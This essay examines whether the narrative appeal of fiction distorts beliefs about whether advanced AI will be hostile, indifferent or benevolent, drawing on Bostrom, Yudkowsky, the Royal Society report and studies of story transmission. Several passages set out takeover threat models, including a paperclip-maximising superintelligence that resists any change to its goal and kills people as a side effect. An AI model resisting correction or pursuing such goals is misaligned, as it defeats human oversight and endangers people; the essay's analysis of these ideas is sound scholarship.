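# How Narrative Appeal Shapes Beliefs About Whether Advanced AI Will Be Benevolent or Hostile

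## The claim that dramatic stories distort beliefs about AI's motives

People who study the long-run risks of artificial intelligence spend a good deal of their time asking what a superintelligence, a machine that outthinks the best human minds in practically every field, would try to do. Nobody has such a machine to observe, so people answer from theory, from the behaviour of weaker systems, and from what they have read and watched. Stories about intelligent machines are ancient. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, begins its history of imagined machines with the *Iliad*, in which the smith-god Hephaestus has intelligent golden maidservants.

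Some AI researchers and literary scholars suspect that fiction about AI misleads people. Narrative appeal consists of the qualities that get a story written, bought, remembered and retold, such as conflict, vivid characters and a clear ending. A story can have all of these without describing anything likely to happen. These critics argue that if gripping stories are the ones that survive, and a machine that turns on its makers is more gripping than one that does bookkeeping, then anyone who learns about AI from stories will get a false impression of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "good-story bias" for the general error of judging a scenario more probable because it would make a good story.

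It is a tidy claim, and it bundles together several smaller ones that could fail separately.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. Writers, studios and audiences select stories for their drama.
2. Some AI motives make better drama than others.
3. Exposure to stories changes what people believe about real AI.
4. The selection does not track what is likely.
5. So people hold skewed beliefs about AI's motives, and should correct them.

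The fifth line is the conclusion, but people often use it as a premise when they tell someone that a worry about AI came from films.

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when someone picks the cases people see for a reason other than their being typical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writers come up with 100 AI plots, ten of which have a hostile machine. Studios buy half of the hostile plots and one in thirty of the other ninety, so audiences see eight films, five of them about hostile machines. Hostile machines appear in a tenth of the plots but more than half of the films, even though nobody has lied or learned anything about machines.

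A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. Someone about to read the safety tests on a new AI system already has a rough estimate of how likely such systems are to turn on people. Two readers who start at 1 in 100 and 1 in 3 can study the same results, reason correctly, and still reach very different conclusions. If forty years of films set a reader's starting estimate, the films affect the conclusion even though nobody mentions them.

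Premises 1 and 2 concern the stories themselves, and "How often fictional AI is hostile, and why writers choose conflict" tests them against counts of films and books. Premise 3 concerns audiences. "How stories change what people believe" covers the general experiments, "Whether AI fiction makes people expect hostile AI" covers those about AI, and "What nuclear and biotechnology fiction did to opinion and policy" covers the historical record. For premise 4, "Why a story is weak evidence about the future" explains the reasoning, "Forecasts of AI written as stories" covers authors who wanted both drama and accuracy, and "Why resemblance to fiction does not refute a danger" discusses what follows if a dramatic outcome is also likely. The premise could also fail because language models learn from text that includes fiction about AI, so a popular story might help bring about the behaviour it depicts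 ("AI systems that learn from stories about AI"). "How researchers and policymakers can correct for the bias" and "What the evidence supports" discuss the conclusion.

The first four premises, even if true, are not enough to establish the conclusion. Audiences may already discount what they see on screen. Other influences may push beliefs the opposite way, such as company advertising, which rarely shows AI turning against people. The instruction to correct a belief is also of little use without some idea of how far to move it, which none of the premises provides.

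### Hostile, indifferent and benevolent AI

Talk about AI in fiction usually runs on two categories, good machines and bad ones. The subject needs three.

A hostile AI wants to harm or dominate people. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the robot Radius tells the woman trying to save it from destruction, "I want to be master over people." An indifferent AI harms people as a side effect of pursuing another goal, without wishing them ill. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gives the stock example of a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips, and which converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. A benevolent AI reliably acts for people's good, like the Minds that govern society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels.

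Most arguments that AI could be catastrophic concern AI that is indifferent to people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, told the economist Bryan Caplan in a published exchange (Caplan 2016) that an AI "doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you". He argued that people are made of atoms that have other uses, and leaving people alive would mean giving up those uses. Caplan, who does not believe in AI doom, readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

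The essay *But why would the AI kill us* argues that a superintelligence could kill everyone without malice, even though Earth holds a trivial share of the energy and matter within its reach and it could leave people alone and mine asteroids. An AI that wants energy will want the sun, and if it encloses the sun to collect the output, everything on Earth freezes. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, on the podcast Clearer Thinking, described very smart systems rearranging the world for "their own weird purposes", with human deaths as a side effect. Showing that machines have no reason to hate anyone doesn't refute this argument. Whether any of this is likely is a separate question, and the argument would be wrong if, for example, AIs came to care about people in the ordinary course of training, or if no system ever got that powerful.

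Hostile and indifferent AI can look much the same from the outside. Bostrom's paperclip maker resists "with all its might" any attempt to change its goal, since a machine with a new goal would make fewer paperclips. On film, that resistance would look a lot like a robot revolt. The motives still matter because they call for different precautions. Radius has grievances, so better treatment might have prevented the revolt, but it would make no difference to the paperclip maker.

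People who sort machines into good and evil tend to hear a warning about an indifferent AI as a warning about an evil one. Yudkowsky complains in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time the first response mentions *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. People who reject the image of the evil robot can still reason badly. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes people who reason that an AI must be cold inside because it is a machine, and then conclude that it would feel disgust at messy human emotions, even though disgust is itself an emotion.

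The four premises don't settle whether someone who accepts the claim about dramatic stories should worry less about AI. A filmgoer might give hostile AI a 30 per cent chance, decide that the figure came from films, and cut it to 5 per cent. If she moves the other 25 points to benevolent AI, she should worry less, but if she moves them to indifferent AI, she should worry about as much as before.

The three kinds do not quite cover every possibility. Bostrom also warns of a superintelligence that serves only the people who built it, which would be benevolent to that small group but not to anyone else.

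### Imagining, expecting and wanting

The claim that stories shape how people think about AI can mean at least three things. A story may bring a possibility to mind in some detail, change how likely people think it is, or change what they want done about it, whether by governments, companies or themselves.

People often picture an AI catastrophe vividly, or want protection against one, without expecting it to happen. A *Terminator* fan can describe the machines' war on humanity in detail and believe it has no chance of happening. Someone else may put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 per cent and still want severe restrictions, because they consider that risk too high. So an experiment showing that a film makes killer robots easier to picture does not show that viewers think them likelier, and a poll showing support for regulation is weak evidence of what respondents expect AI to do. Premise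 3 of the argument, as people normally mean it, is about what people expect.

Writers on the subject move between the three effects without separating them. The Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017), which introduced the research that led to the 2018 report, mainly suggested that narratives can determine "what is salient" about a technology. That is mostly a point about imagining. The 2018 report says that stories bring alternative futures to the surface, create false expectations, and may sway research funding and regulation. Those claims cover all three effects, and evidence for one would not establish the others.

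The influence of stories on what people want done about AI is the hardest to establish. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares rival visions of AI and the policies that go with them. MIRI foresees machines that escape control and threaten human survival, and asks governments to halt AI development or regulate it strictly. The investor Marc Andreessen foresees limitless growth, with technology able to solve every material problem, and his vision goes with faster AI development. A third camp hopes for technology that serves marginalised communities, and would refuse harmful systems even where engineers could build them. Each vision matches its policy demands, but this does not show which came first, because a group that already wants fewer rules has good reason to tell a story about abundance.

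### From *R.U.R.* to the 2018 report

Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* in 1920, and it opened in Prague the following January. The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Its robots are artificial people made of something like flesh. A factory sells them as workers and soldiers, and they eventually rise up and wipe out humanity.

Čapek's *R.U.R.* is best remembered for its robot uprising, but people are in trouble well before the robots take the factory. Newspapers report a week without a single human birth, and one of the factory's scientists explains that with so many robots about, people have become superfluous. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse and governments want more robots for their armies. Jordan points out in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* that humanity is doomed before the robot Radius leads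 any revolution. Čapek protested at the time that critics had focused on the wrong thing. Seton Hill University's page on the play quotes him as saying he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". Much of the threat to people in *R.U.R.* comes from commerce and convenience, with no ill will behind it, but the tradition that followed kept the uprising.

Something similar had already happened to *Frankenstein*. According to Aberystwyth University's page on Asimov and the fear of technology, the creature in Mary Shelley's novel turns violent only after its maker abandons it, while the popular films encourage audiences to see it as evil from the start. In both cases, retelling made the motive simpler and more hostile, as premises 1 and 2 would predict. But these are only two cases, and both are among the most famous stories in the genre, which introduces its own selection effect.

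The American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov made the first well-known complaint about the pattern. In *The Rest of the Robots*, Asimov (1964) summarizes the stock plot of the magazines he read in the 1930s as "robots were created and destroyed their creator", a line he prints three times. He writes that he had grown tired of this "dull hundred-times-old tale". From about 1940 he wrote stories about robots whose engineers had made them safe, and in some of them he called the public's dread of robots the "Frankenstein complex". He objected to idealized robots as well as villains, recalling in the anthology *Robots* that he had tired of robots that were "unrealistically wicked or unrealistically noble".

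Some of this is a matter of taste, and a dull plot may still be true. Asimov's claim about engineering is the part that bears on premise 4. He argues that people who design a robot's thought processes will build in safeguards, just as knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves. This assumes that somebody designs the thought processes, which Soares denies about present-day AI. On Clearer Thinking, he says that making it is "a bit like growing an organism" and that the results do things nobody asked for. If he is right, Asimov's comparison loses most of its force.

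Asimov's stories needed drama too. His fictional robots follow laws meant to keep them obedient and harmless, but "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" says the literary scholar Kanta Dihal in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists Dihal as one of seven authors on the 2018 report, the fullest institutional statement of the worry. The project grew out of questions raised when the Royal Society consulted the British public about machine learning, and out of the Society's work with the British Academy on data governance. Between May 2017 and May 2018, the organisers held four workshops in Cambridge and London for more than 150 people, including AI researchers, historians, literary scholars, journalists and politicians.

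They fault stories about AI in the English-speaking West for favouring machines with humanlike bodies, for running to utopian or dystopian extremes, and for lacking variety in their authors, their protagonists and the kinds of AI they portray. Humanlike bodies also affect the motives these machines are given. Film and television need actors, who play human emotions and would have little to work with in an indifferent AI, so the machine ends up with human reasons for what it does.

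The report's explanation for this is close to premises 1 and 2. Storytelling "favours conflict", and a perfect world in which nothing goes wrong makes "a dull story". Studios narrow the range further for financial reasons, by approving films that resemble earlier successes. In an interview quoted in the report, the director Lana Wachowski complains that "the system abhors originality". Prejudice and unequal access to training and funding also restrict who gets to tell the stories.

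The paper warns that fiction can inflate hopes as well as fears. Inflated hopes feed hype and then disappointment, and both extremes draw attention away from problems such as biased decisions and lost privacy, which are harder to turn into a compelling plot. Its proposed remedies include a wider range of authors and more public dialogue.

The report is fairly thin evidence. By its own description, it is a write-up of workshop discussions rather than a systematic review, so its statements about how stories affect public belief are mostly expert opinion. Its judgment of which fears are false also relied on the view that much of what fiction depicts was decades if not centuries away, an estimate that now looks too long.

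A comparison with Japan complicates the claim that dramatic stories distort beliefs about AI's motives. According to the Royal Society, the figure that most often represents intelligent machines in Britain is the Terminator, while in Japan it is Doraemon, a friendly blue robot cat. Japanese audiences presumably enjoy conflict as much as British ones do, so a taste for drama cannot by itself explain why the best-known robot is hostile in one country and friendly in the other.

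## Why a story is weak evidence about the future

People who bring up *The Terminator* in a discussion of AI know it is fiction. If challenged, they tend to say that they meant it as an example, or that science-fiction writers have already thought a lot about the future and it would be wasteful to start again. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky argues against that defence. The fallacy is treating events in a story as if they were observations of the world, and Yudkowsky thinks people can do this without believing any of the story.

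### What goes wrong when a film starts the discussion

A forecaster who doesn't know something can admit it or spread probability over several answers, but a novelist has to choose one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero, Bob Merkelthud, creeps through an alien spacecraft with a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 per cent. There is also a significant chance that somebody called Susan Wifflefoofer is there instead. Nobody would read a whole novel like this, so a real author settles on one hero, one weapon and every other detail, down to the colour of the earrings. Each choice makes the whole story less likely to match what happens, though readers often feel that detail makes it more believable (the conjunction fallacy, covered in "How stories change what people believe").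 People then refer to all these choices by a short title, as if they were a single idea.

Yudkowsky measures how much evidence a claim needs in bits, where each bit doubles the odds that the claim is true. He treats the idea that AIs will put people in capsules, as they do in *The Matrix*, as a 100-bit proposition, with starting odds of roughly one in a million trillion trillion. After 98 bits of evidence the odds would be 1 to 4, and a handful more bits would make the idea nearly certain. Almost all of the evidence is therefore needed to identify a possibility worth discussing, and someone who opens with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has picked one without that evidence.

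The figure of 100 bits is figurative, since Yudkowsky doesn't derive it. It fits the capsules much better than the general idea most people take from such films, which is that powerful machines might turn on us. Picking out one motive from hostile, indifferent and benevolent takes less than two bits. So the argument is very strong against a film's plot but fairly weak against the general idea, which a sensible person might consider possible without having seen any films.

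Yudkowsky's complaint about framing also applies to a story's overall theme. *The Matrix* brings to mind robot armies that defeat humanity after a long struggle, so people ask who would win and who should, rather than how many kinds of mind an engineer could build or how much the outcome depends on how the first systems start out. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, which he compares to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes. Even someone who explains why machines would have no reason to hate us spends the conversation on hostile AI and may never get to indifferent AI.

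The last part of the argument is that people can remember fictional events as if they had happened. Filmgoers did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, so in one sense they plainly disbelieve what they saw. Yet when Yudkowsky says "Suppose we build a very smart AI," people reply, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" He reports that they ask this as if the film were a historical case from somewhere else, like a nuclear war on Alpha Centauri. He gives a similar account of the Borg, the cold, half-mechanical people of *Star Trek*. Viewers see three of them, form a category as they would after seeing three zebras, and then expect anyone with a computer connected to their brain to belong to it.

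Yudkowsky admits to the same mistake. Someone in a discussion had cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character with advanced technology in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, as evidence that brain-computer interfaces would not make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, and only then noticed that he was defending a fictional character's abilities.

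All of this comes from one person's observations of other people's conversations, plus some introspection. It shows that the reasoning is mistaken, but not how common the mistake is or how much it changes people's beliefs.

*Making History Available*, another essay by Yudkowsky, gives a more statistical reason for the rule. Fictional events come from a different distribution than real ones and differ from them in systematic ways. A handful of real industrial accidents is a small and probably unrepresentative sample of what happens in industry, while a handful of fictional accidents is only a sample of what writers write. The essay also describes the opposite error, which is giving real events no more weight than events in a novel. A person who had learned to dismiss every alarming account as "just a story" would be prone to this error.

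### Good-story bias

Yudkowsky borrowed part of his argument from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). In describing what he calls good-story bias, Bostrom supposes that television, films and novels shape our intuitions about which futures are realistic by making some of them familiar. Few films show humankind suddenly going extinct, with no warning and nobody to replace us. Bostrom says such an extinction may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes beat back an invasion of robots, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch". Because people rarely see it in films, they can come to think of sudden extinction as too far-fetched to take seriously.

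The bias towards risks that make good stories can lead people to underrate danger as well as overrate it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman gives a 5 per cent chance to a robot war and a 1 per cent chance to a sudden extinction that nobody sees coming. She decides that films explain much of the gap and changes the figures to 3 and 4 per cent. She is now less worried about robots, but her total has risen from 6 per cent to 7. Bostrom says that correcting for the bias would move probability towards risks that are hard to make into a story, and might raise the total. A superintelligence that kills everyone while making paperclips is much closer to the sudden extinction than to the robot war, because it needs no villain or battle.

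But some dull futures are harmless, such as one in which an AI does the accounts for a century without causing trouble. Anyone who raises the probability of boring scenarios ought to raise that one too. It may take more probability from the robot war than sudden extinction does, in which case the total probability of disaster falls. Bostrom's "possibly" is therefore an important qualification. Good-story bias is a reason to distrust how a person has divided up the probabilities, but it doesn't determine whether their total for disaster is too high or too low.

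Bostrom also called the data on how people misjudge risks "ambiguous". Many researchers believed that the public overestimates the risk of heavily publicised dangers such as plane crashes and murders, but according to one study he cites, the available data are consistent with people estimating risks more or less rationally.

Forecasters can make a version of this mistake even if they never watch films. The Alignment Forum's *Good-Story Bias*, a short reference entry on Bostrom's term, defines the bias as shaping predictions to sound good as stories "when nature optimizes for no such thing". Bostrom had in mind an audience that has absorbed too many plots, but this definition also covers a forecaster who publishes the more exciting of two predictions.

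The same entry links to "Tell Your Anti-Story", a blog post in which the economist Robin Hanson advises readers to find the ways fiction tends to depart from reality and move their estimates of reality in the other direction. Hanson's example is the teen comedy, in which parents are clueless but ready to help when asked. A teenager should conclude that real parents know more than they seem to and are less available. In *Biases Of Fiction*, Hanson draws on a writing teacher's advice to beginners to list more of these departures. Fictional people have simpler and clearer motives than real people and fight more openly for what they want. Their plans decide what happens more often than luck or large social forces do.

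Hanson was writing about people. If his rule also applied to machines, we would expect AI systems to have muddled motives that are hard to read, and outcomes to depend more on accident than on anyone's plan, including the machine's. That prospect is not reassuring, but it differs from the one in *The Terminator*.

The rule makes sense only for an estimate that fiction has already influenced. Someone unaffected by films about robots might read theory and safety tests and estimate a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI will be hostile. If she lowers that to 5 per cent because hostile AI sounds like a film, she introduces an error by correcting for an influence that was never there.

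### How far one film should move a belief

How much a film should change someone's mind depends partly on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy. The test comes back positive for 90 per cent of sick patients and 30 per cent of healthy ones, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 3. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, so a patient who tests positive has about a 43 per cent chance of being sick.

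In the AI version of this example, hostile AI replaces the illness, and the existence of a film about hostile AI replaces the positive test. This example uses a prior of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. All the numbers in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| What the viewer assumes | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability of hostile AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers would make the film equally often either way | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
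| The film is as informative as the medical test | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Fiction tracks the truth very slightly | 1.1 | 1.1 to 9 | about 10.9% |
| Ten films, each slightly informative and independent | about 2.6 | 2.6 to 9 | about 22% |
| Ten films, nine of them pure copies of the first | 1.1 | 1.1 to 9 | about 10.9% |

The first row gives the sceptic's case. Studios make films about murderous robots because people buy tickets, and people would buy the same tickets in a world where real AI would turn out to be kind. If so, the film is equally likely to exist in both worlds, and the viewer should stay at 10 per cent, however frightening the film was. A machine that engineers build in 2040 can't influence a screenwriter in 1984. The film is evidence about the machine only if the writer knew something about engineering, power or human carelessness that also bears on how the machine turns out.

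Some writers probably do know something of the kind, so the ratio may be a little above 1. Yudkowsky allows for this in his discussion of Tunç Blumenthal. Vinge invented the character's weakness, so it isn't a fact about brain-computer interfaces, but his choice may reflect what he expected of them. That choice deserves as much weight as Vinge's forecasts, discounted for the chance that he just needed a weak character.

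A viewer who gives one film a likelihood ratio of 3 raises her estimate of the chance that AI will be hostile from 10 to 25 per cent on the basis of a marketing decision. If she did the same with each new film, her estimate would reach 50 per cent after the second, 75 after the third and more than 99.9 after the tenth. People don't become certain that AI will be hostile after watching a season of robot films, so ordinary viewers can't be reasoning quite this way. They either discount films heavily from the start or give later ones little weight.

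The later films should add little, because they are rarely independent. If ten writers had each studied the question and separately concluded that AI would be hostile, their agreement would be useful evidence, even if each was only slightly better than chance. But if nine of them wrote about robot uprisings because the first one sold, the ten films reflect only one writer's judgement, and the right answer is close to 10.9 per cent. Real films fall somewhere between these two cases.

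People often fail to allow for overlap between sources. In experiments, Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people count overlapping signals as if they were separate, so their beliefs react too strongly to the "telling and re-telling of stories". They give the news media as a prime example of overlapping signals, and they found that people differ a good deal in how badly they make this mistake. The result doesn't show whether people also double-count films, which they know are invented, but it does make it risky to assume that audiences will notice when ten films should count as only one piece of evidence.

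What matters in all of these cases is how someone chose the things you see. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, another essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, where heads and tails are equally likely to be the favoured side. A friend flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads? Yudkowsky's answer is that it could be almost anything, and it is easy to work out why:

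- If the friend settled on those three flips before tossing the coin, the report is three honest observations, and the probability is about 89 per cent.
- If the friend reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability drops to about 6 per cent.
- If the friend goes looking for three heads to report and ignores everything else, the probability is about 59 per cent, not far from the 50 per cent you started with.

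The film industry is most like the friend who goes looking for heads. It would find its hostile robots in almost any world.

Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing evidence just because someone selected it, a warning that applies to much discussion of science fiction. That objection could be used against any evidence, and people reach for it when they dislike the conclusion. He imagines a salesman trying to sell a box that may hold a diamond. The salesman truthfully points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. Although he chose what to mention, the stamp still makes a diamond more likely. Similarly, a novelist may have a character make a good argument about AI. The argument is as good as it would have been in a journal, even though the novel's publication is almost worthless as evidence.

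### Fiction as a thought experiment

The best objection to Yudkowsky is that even if fiction is a poor sample, this may not matter, because readers can use stories as thought experiments. Physicists and philosophers often reason from invented cases, and people generally don't expect those cases to be representative.

In her 1976 introduction to *The Left Hand of Darkness*, Le Guin defends the novel, and a lot of other science fiction, as a thought experiment about what would happen if, say, a young doctor created a human being in his laboratory or the Allies had lost the Second World War. "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive," she writes, and she leaves prediction to prophets, clairvoyants and futurologists. She is particularly critical of stories that take a present trend and intensify it. She compares this method to feeding mice huge doses of a food additive, which almost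 always gives them cancer, and says that such stories generally end somewhere between the loss of human liberty and the end of life on Earth. Her defence of science fiction is a good one, but it doesn't support citing *The Terminator* as a guide to what AI will do.

Thought experiments are more useful for finding flaws in a plan. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a person, or to let a person come to harm by doing nothing. A robot that followed this to the letter would have to stop people from climbing rocks and eating ice cream, and it could hardly permit anything as dangerous as childbirth. The safest arrangement might be to lock everyone in a padded room. Even if this scenario is far-fetched, it undermines the claim that the law would make robots safe, because one example of how something can go wrong is enough to disprove a claim that it can't.

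That example doesn't require a film, or even a character. Philosophers disagree about whether the rest of the fiction helps. Elgin (1993), in *Understanding*, calls literary fictions "aesthetic thought experiments". On this view, a novel and a laboratory experiment both pick out certain features of the world so that people can examine them. Borstner and Todorović (2025), in *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details*, reply that an experiment works by removing whatever might confuse the result, while a novel includes it. Emotional language, subplots and a sympathetic hero are good for a story, but they also tend to sway a reader's judgement for no good reason.

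Borstner and Todorović test this on two other works by Le Guin. *The Matter of Seggri* describes a planet with sixteen women for every man, where women keep men out of the colleges, supposedly for the men's own good. The story makes the old excuses for excluding women look absurd. A bare summary does too, which suggests that the argument was sound and the drama only made it more persuasive. The other work is a satire that mocks vegetarians on the grounds that plants may suffer too. Le Guin describes the torments of vegetables at length and with some relish. Without those descriptions the argument fails, because farm animals eat plants, so meat eaters are responsible for more dead plants than vegetarians are.

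This test also works on AI stories. A reader can take out the actors, the music and the red glowing eyes, and check whether there is still a reason to expect the machine to do what it did. Bostrom's paperclip maker passes because it was always little more than an argument. Many film robots fail because they acted as they did only to give the plot an enemy. Borstner and Todorović are not optimistic about the method, however. Somebody has to decide which details matter, and a reader who already fears AI, or thinks the fear is silly, will tend to extract the thought experiment that supports her view.

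Extracting the argument from a story also doesn't show how likely any of it is. The economist Tyler Cowen addresses this in *Is a Novel a Model?* (2005), which mostly defends novels. He grants that novels are not data, and compares them to the models and simulations that economists use. Some science fiction closely resembles a model, in that the author describes a world with a new technology, disturbs it, and traces the effects. Novelists can also simulate far more scenarios than history has provided, which is an advantage for a subject with no historical examples, like superintelligence.

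Readers check a novel's simulation against their own experience, and Cowen thinks this works tolerably well for human behaviour. Most people know enough about self-deception to tell whether Tolstoy describes it accurately. The check works badly for factual claims about the world, and Cowen points to utopian novels that moved their readers even though the authors were wrong about how societies function. It also works badly for AI, because nobody has experienced being a superintelligence. When a film's machine seems convincing, the audience has only checked whether it behaves like a person.

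Cowen also borrows the idea that economic models serve as "existence theorems", which establish that something could happen. His example is the Giffen good, a product that people buy more of when its price goes up. A model can show how this happens and give some idea of how often, because it happens only if the product is a necessity that takes up a large part of the buyer's budget, and few products fit that description. The economist has written down the assumptions, so anyone can ask how commonly they hold. This is much harder to do with a novel, because its assumptions are implicit in the plot.

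The robot that locks people up for their own safety is an existence theorem in this sense. It gives someone who had never considered the possibility a good reason to stop treating the chance as zero. To estimate the probability, she would need to know whether any engineer would really give a machine a rule to keep people safe, whether the machine would take it literally, and whether anyone could switch it off in time. The film's plot requires the answers to be yes, yes and no, so she has to find the real answers some other way. She then has to combine them, which is also difficult ("Forecasts of AI written as stories").

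## How often fictional AI is hostile, and why writers choose conflict

Premises 1 and 2 concern which stories get made and why. They are easier to check than the rest of the argument because we can count films but not future AI systems. Several people have done such counts, including a team at Google DeepMind and a designer who reviews the computer interfaces in science fiction. Depending on what they counted, between about a quarter and nearly four-fifths of fictional AI is portrayed negatively.

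### How a plot reaches an audience

A story about AI goes through several rounds of selection. A writer has to think it worth writing, someone has to pay for it, and an audience has to choose it over other entertainment. Then people have to remember it and pass it on.

The designer Chris Noessel, who surveyed AI in film and television for Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI*, thinks superintelligence is a problem for writers. A machine that can always outthink the human characters leaves them very little to do. Writers get round this by making the machine less clever than it ought to be, as with Skynet in the *Terminator* films, or by giving it weaknesses that people can exploit, as in *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. If the superintelligence is also benevolent, there may be no story left, because "Everything just…works." A wicked machine, like an invading alien, also gives the audience a villain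 to hate without condemning any country or ideology, which presumably helps studios sell tickets worldwide.

Writers respond to the news as well as to the needs of the plot. According to the NZ Herald, the director Chris Weitz began work on the film *AfrAId* wanting to explore how technology companies exploit personal data, and had no plan for an AI supervillain. He made a malicious AI the focus after ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E began to astonish people. Real AI influenced the plot only by making the subject topical, since nothing about ChatGPT's early success suggested that it was malicious.

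Writers can usually find a threat in a hope about AI. Machines that keep people alive for centuries might leave them no longer recognisably themselves. Machines that do all the work put workers out of a job, and people whose every desire is satisfied by machines no longer need each other. A robot army that gives its owner power over everyone else might turn on the owner. In each case, the hope becomes a fear when people lose control of what they built. But only the robot army has to be hostile, since a perfectly kind AI could still put everyone out of work or leave them with no need of friends. The need for something to go wrong therefore doesn't by itself explain why writers would choose a machine that hates people.

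Audiences and investors seem to reward stories in which things go wrong and then right again. *Narrative reversals and story success* (Knight, Rocklage and Bart, 2024) found that, in a sample of 30,000 films, television shows, novels and fundraising pitches, those with more reversals of fortune, and more dramatic ones, were more successful. The study identified reversals by using software to track how positive or negative the language was over the course of each story. A story about a superintelligence that runs the world well throughout would have few reversals, and so would one about a superintelligence that kills everybody overnight. But a gentle robot on the run from people who want to scrap it can have as many narrow escapes as the victims of a killer robot. The result is good evidence that drama sells (premise 1), but much weaker evidence about which motives make the best drama (premise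 2).

### What survives retelling

Psychologists study retelling with transmission chains, a laboratory version of the children's game of whispering a message from one person to the next. In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues passed a story along 92 chains of four people each. The story contained clearly good, clearly bad and ambiguous events. The bad events survived better than the good ones, and people gave the ambiguous events a darker meaning as they retold the story. Roughly the same thing happened to Frankenstein's creature between the novel and the films. Anxiety made no difference to the effect, though the researchers had expected it to strengthen it.

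Timothy Blaine and Pascal Boyer argue that people favour information about danger over bad news in general. According to the American Council on Science and Health, they used short descriptions of products such as hair dye and running shoes, some of which mentioned a threat. Their abstract, reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), describes four studies. In three, which used transmission chains, people preferred to pass on threats over other material, and a general preference for negative or emotional material did not explain this. In the fourth, people also preferred threats when choosing what to find out about.

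Describing a threat as very unlikely did not eliminate the preference. This finding matters most for AI, because it suggests that stories about improbable dangers can spread widely even among people who know the dangers are improbable. How often someone has heard about a robot uprising would then be a poor guide to how likely one is.

People may also pass on warnings because it makes them look competent. *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* found that people take a warning as a sign that its source is competent. Its experiments compared texts that were identical except for a few sentences. One version of a text about trekking in the Amazon warned of leeches that can cause serious burns, while another mentioned the region's poverty.

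Still, films don't spread in quite the way these stories did, because people can recommend a film without retelling it from memory. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, tested whether this difference matters. In the first experiment, 1,080 people retold short stories in chains of three. Each story came in two versions that differed by one detail, and people preserved more of a story if the detail was negative or threatening. In the second, 1,200 people read the same stories and said whether they would share them online. They were more willing to share the negative version than the neutral one, but a threatening detail gave no detectable advantage. Recommending a film is more like sharing a post than retelling a story, so the chain experiments may exaggerate how much a film gains from being about a threat.

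Stories about kind machines may have some advantages too. Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Social transmission favours the ‘morally good’ over the ‘merely arousing’*, found that people did not generally prefer to retell moral content, but that stories of good behaviour spread better than material that was only exciting. However, *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* reports that negative emotion was among the strongest influences on what people passed on, and that positive emotion gave no such benefit. Both findings could hold if people like to retell good deeds but not happy states of affairs. People would then be more likely to retell a story about a robot that sacrifices itself to save a child than one about a robot that keeps every child safe without incident.

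None of this research was about AI, and a product warning differs greatly from a feature film. But the findings fit the experience of people who work on AI risk. Emilia Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and other technologies. She recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute started talking about the subject, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it".

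### Counting the villains

*How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, from the data newsletter Stat Significant, is the largest count. It used a model trained to read more than 24,000 film summaries on Wikipedia, pick out the films with an AI character, and classify the character as a friend or foe of humanity. The AI was a villain in about half of these films, a proportion that has hardly changed in seventy years. Films with AI have become more common, however, and now make up nearly 15 per cent of mainstream releases.

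The newsletter doesn't report how often the model classified films correctly, so the figure could be quite inaccurate. It also describes the result as a roughly 50 per cent chance that "AI will seek our annihilation". The data don't support a claim that strong, because an AI villain in a film may only want to kill one family or steal money.

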